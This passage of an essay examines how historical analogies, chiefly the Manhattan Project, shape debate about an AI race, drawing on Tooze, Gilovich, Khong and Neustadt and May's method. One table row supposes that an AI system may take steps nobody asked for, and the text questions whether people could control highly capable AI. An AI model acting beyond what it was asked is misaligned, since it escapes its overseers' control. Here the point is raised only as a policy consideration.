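- **To borrow concepts.** One group combined a model of nuclear arms races with models of companies racing for a patent. They found that safety research could increase the danger from AI if it encouraged developers to release less mature systems sooner.
- **To learn what may fail.** Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes that AI developers can't count on secrecy to give them a long lead in which to work on safety.
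- **To consider bolder policies.** In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, but governments had seriously discussed an idea that would normally have seemed naive.

Hatz is right that large differences don't spoil these uses. But each use helps people decide what to do about AI when they already think it is dangerous. None of them shows that AI is as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, though many listeners will conclude that from the comparison.

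Her selection also favours the comparison. She left out works that made no recommendations for AI or didn't examine a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, so someone who briefly considered the comparison and rejected it would not appear among the 43. Researchers can also draw different lessons from the same events. Szilard tried to persuade other physicists to keep their work on fission secret. The researcher Katja Grace judges that he had limited success at best, but may have made physicists more aware of how others could use their work. Two other researchers warn that secrecy can destroy the trust that countries need to cooperate. Nobody can test these views by rerunning the nuclear age with more or less secrecy.

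### The comfort of a known ending

A comparison that sounds alarming can also be too reassuring. The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, argues that people who are unsure about the present often use a story from the past whose happy ending they don't need to mention. When they invoke the Manhattan Project, listeners already know that the United States built the bomb first and won the war, and that the later arms race never became a nuclear war. Tooze notices that people who make this comparison talk less about Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

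The White House has linked its Genesis Mission for AI to the Manhattan Project. In *No, the AI Race Is Not Today's "Manhattan Project"* (Caixin, 2026), the Chinese version of a newspaper column, Tooze writes that this link is meant to create urgency and drama while also offering some reassurance.

Hindsight probably adds to the comfort. People who learn how an event turned out tend to think the outcome was likely all along, usually without realising that the knowledge has changed their judgement. But the people who built the bomb didn't know whether it would work or whether Germany would get one first.

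Tooze thinks the most important difference is who pays for the work. The American government could have closed the Manhattan Project without crashing the stock market. Investors and lenders have put so much money into AI that a halt might cause a crash, which gives governments and companies a strong reason to carry on. This difference matters because it affects whether anyone could stop the race. Tooze's claim about comfort has less support, because he offers no evidence of how listeners react. People who hear about Hiroshima may react quite differently from people who hear about brilliant scientists in the desert.

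### Do comparisons change people's minds?

Psychologists have tested whether irrelevant comparisons influence people. In *Seeing the past in the present* (Gilovich, 1981), 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated imaginary players. They gave higher ratings to players whose descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position.

Thomas Gilovich asked 42 political science students how the United States should respond to an imaginary international crisis. The descriptions included details that recalled either the Second World War or Vietnam but had no bearing on whether intervention would work. For example, refugees fled in railway boxcars in the Second World War version and in small boats in the Vietnam version. Students who read the Second World War version were more in favour of intervention.

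These were small experiments, and later research found a weaker effect on forecasts about real events. In *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022) taught some participants that the harsh Treaty of Versailles of 1919 had helped to cause the Second World War. They taught others to blame the Munich Agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Participants then read an invented news article in which the United States was either tough or conciliatory in nuclear talks with Iran. They estimated what Iran would do on a scale from −100 (certain to pursue weapons) to 100 (certain to use nuclear energy peacefully).

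| American policy in the article | Read about Versailles | Read about Munich |
|---|---:|---:|
| First experiment (132 people): conciliatory | 8 | −12 |
| First experiment: tough | −12 | −8 |
| Repeat (392 people): conciliatory | 21 | 14 |
| Repeat: tough | 15 | 7 |

If people apply the lesson they have just read, toughness should worry them more after Versailles and less after Munich. The first experiment's results fit this prediction. In the larger repeat, toughness lowered expectations by 6 or 7 points whichever lesson people had read, so the history made almost no difference on average. Over four experiments, the history had a very small average effect of 0.08 standard deviations. The effect was about three times as large among people who knew less about the present situation. If the same is true of technology, comparisons will have the most influence when a technology is new and few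 people understand it.

Leaders can still gain support by using comparisons. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three experiments with a total of 4,444 Americans, in which a president either did or did not justify a foreign policy with a historical analogy. On average, the analogy raised the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points. But other reasoned justifications, such as expert advice, worked just as well. People may respond to an analogy largely because it gives them a reason, and they would perhaps respond as readily to a better reason.

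### Munich, Korea and Dien Bien Phu

In July 1965 President Lyndon Johnson decided to greatly expand the American war in Vietnam. Khong (1992) studied that decision in *Analogies at War*, using interviews with senior officials and declassified documents. He argues that officials used historical comparisons to decide what to do, as well as to justify it afterwards, and that three comparisons mattered most.

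One such analogy was Munich. *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) quotes a note Johnson wrote to himself that said "To give in = another Munich". Senator Mike Mansfield, who ten years earlier had opposed treating small atomic weapons as ordinary arms, repeatedly told Johnson that Vietnam was not another Munich.

The Korean War suggested that American troops could save a non-communist government in Asia. But China had sent its army into Korea when American forces approached its border, so the comparison was also a reason to escalate gradually.

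The third comparison was with Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had defeated the French in 1954. George Ball, a senior State Department official, warned that the United States might fail as France had. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, answered in a memo that the two cases were very different, because France had been fighting to keep a colony and the French public was deeply divided over the war. The differences were real, but the United States still faced one of the main causes of the French defeat, an enemy prepared to fight for longer. The United States withdrew in 1973 and South Vietnam fell two years later.

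Munich and Dien Bien Phu were both alarming comparisons, but Munich was an argument for fighting in Vietnam and Dien Bien Phu was an argument against it. Kennedy had faced a similar choice during the Cuban missile crisis. General Curtis LeMay, who wanted to bomb Cuba, told him that a naval blockade would be almost as bad as appeasement at Munich. Kennedy chose the blockade. He had read Barbara Tuchman's book on the outbreak of the First World War, and The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* reports that it influenced how he handled the crisis. The comparison with 1914 probably helped to keep the peace, so it would be wrong to conclude from Vietnam that leaders should ignore alarming precedents.

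### Neustadt and May's method

The historian Ernest May found in 1973 that policymakers tend to rely on the first comparison that comes to mind, without testing whether it fits, as Blair and colleagues report. In 1986 he and the political scientist Richard Neustadt published *Thinking in Time*, which recommends a simple exercise for anyone about to act on a comparison:

1. List what is known about the present situation, what is unclear, and what people presume to be true.
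2. List how the past case resembles the present one.
3. List how the two cases differ.

The order matters because someone who starts with the past case may notice only the present facts that match it.

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that equals or exceeds human abilities. The first step of the exercise might give these lists:

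- **Known:** American and Chinese companies compete to build better AI. The most advanced models need large numbers of scarce chips.
- **Unclear:** Nobody knows how long the winner would stay ahead, or whether people could control AI far more capable than they are.
- **Presumed:** China is racing for the same goal, and the world will be safer if the United States gets there first.

The similarities include rivalry between great powers, scarce supplies and scientists who warn about their own work. A less obvious one is that the Manhattan Project began partly because scientists presumed that Germany was close to a bomb. In late 1944 Allied investigators found that Germany was nowhere near one, but the project continued, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for that reason. So even the original race is a reason to check what a rival is really doing, and to decide in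 advance what to do if there turns out to be no race.

A list of differences can become very long. It therefore helps to add a question to the method, which is how each difference affects the outcome:

| Manhattan Project | AI | What the difference affects |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists led the research | Computer scientists lead it | Very little |
| The government paid, and could stop paying | Private investors pay, and companies compete | Whether anyone can stop the race |
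| A rival with stolen plans still had to make uranium or plutonium | A rival with a stolen model needs only computers to run it | How long a lead lasts |
| One explosion showed that the bomb worked | No single test shows that AI has reached the goal | Whether anyone can tell who has won |
| A bomb cannot choose its own target | An AI system may take steps that nobody asked for | Whether the winner controls what it has built |

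The last four differences all weaken the case for a race, because they make winning less valuable or stopping more difficult. They don't refute it, since losing to a hostile country could still be worse. They would matter less if someone cited the Manhattan Project only to show that a government with enough money and talent can build something very difficult in a few years, because that argument needs little more than the similarities.

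Neustadt and May also recommend asking what new facts would change your mind. They took this question from Russell Alexander, a public health expert who advised the American government in 1976, when officials feared that swine flu would repeat the epidemic of 1918. Alexander asked what evidence would persuade them to store the vaccine instead of starting to give it to people, but nobody pursued the question before the programme began. Supporters of an AI race could answer it by saying how they would react to proof that China was not racing, and opponents by saying what test would convince them that people could control the result.
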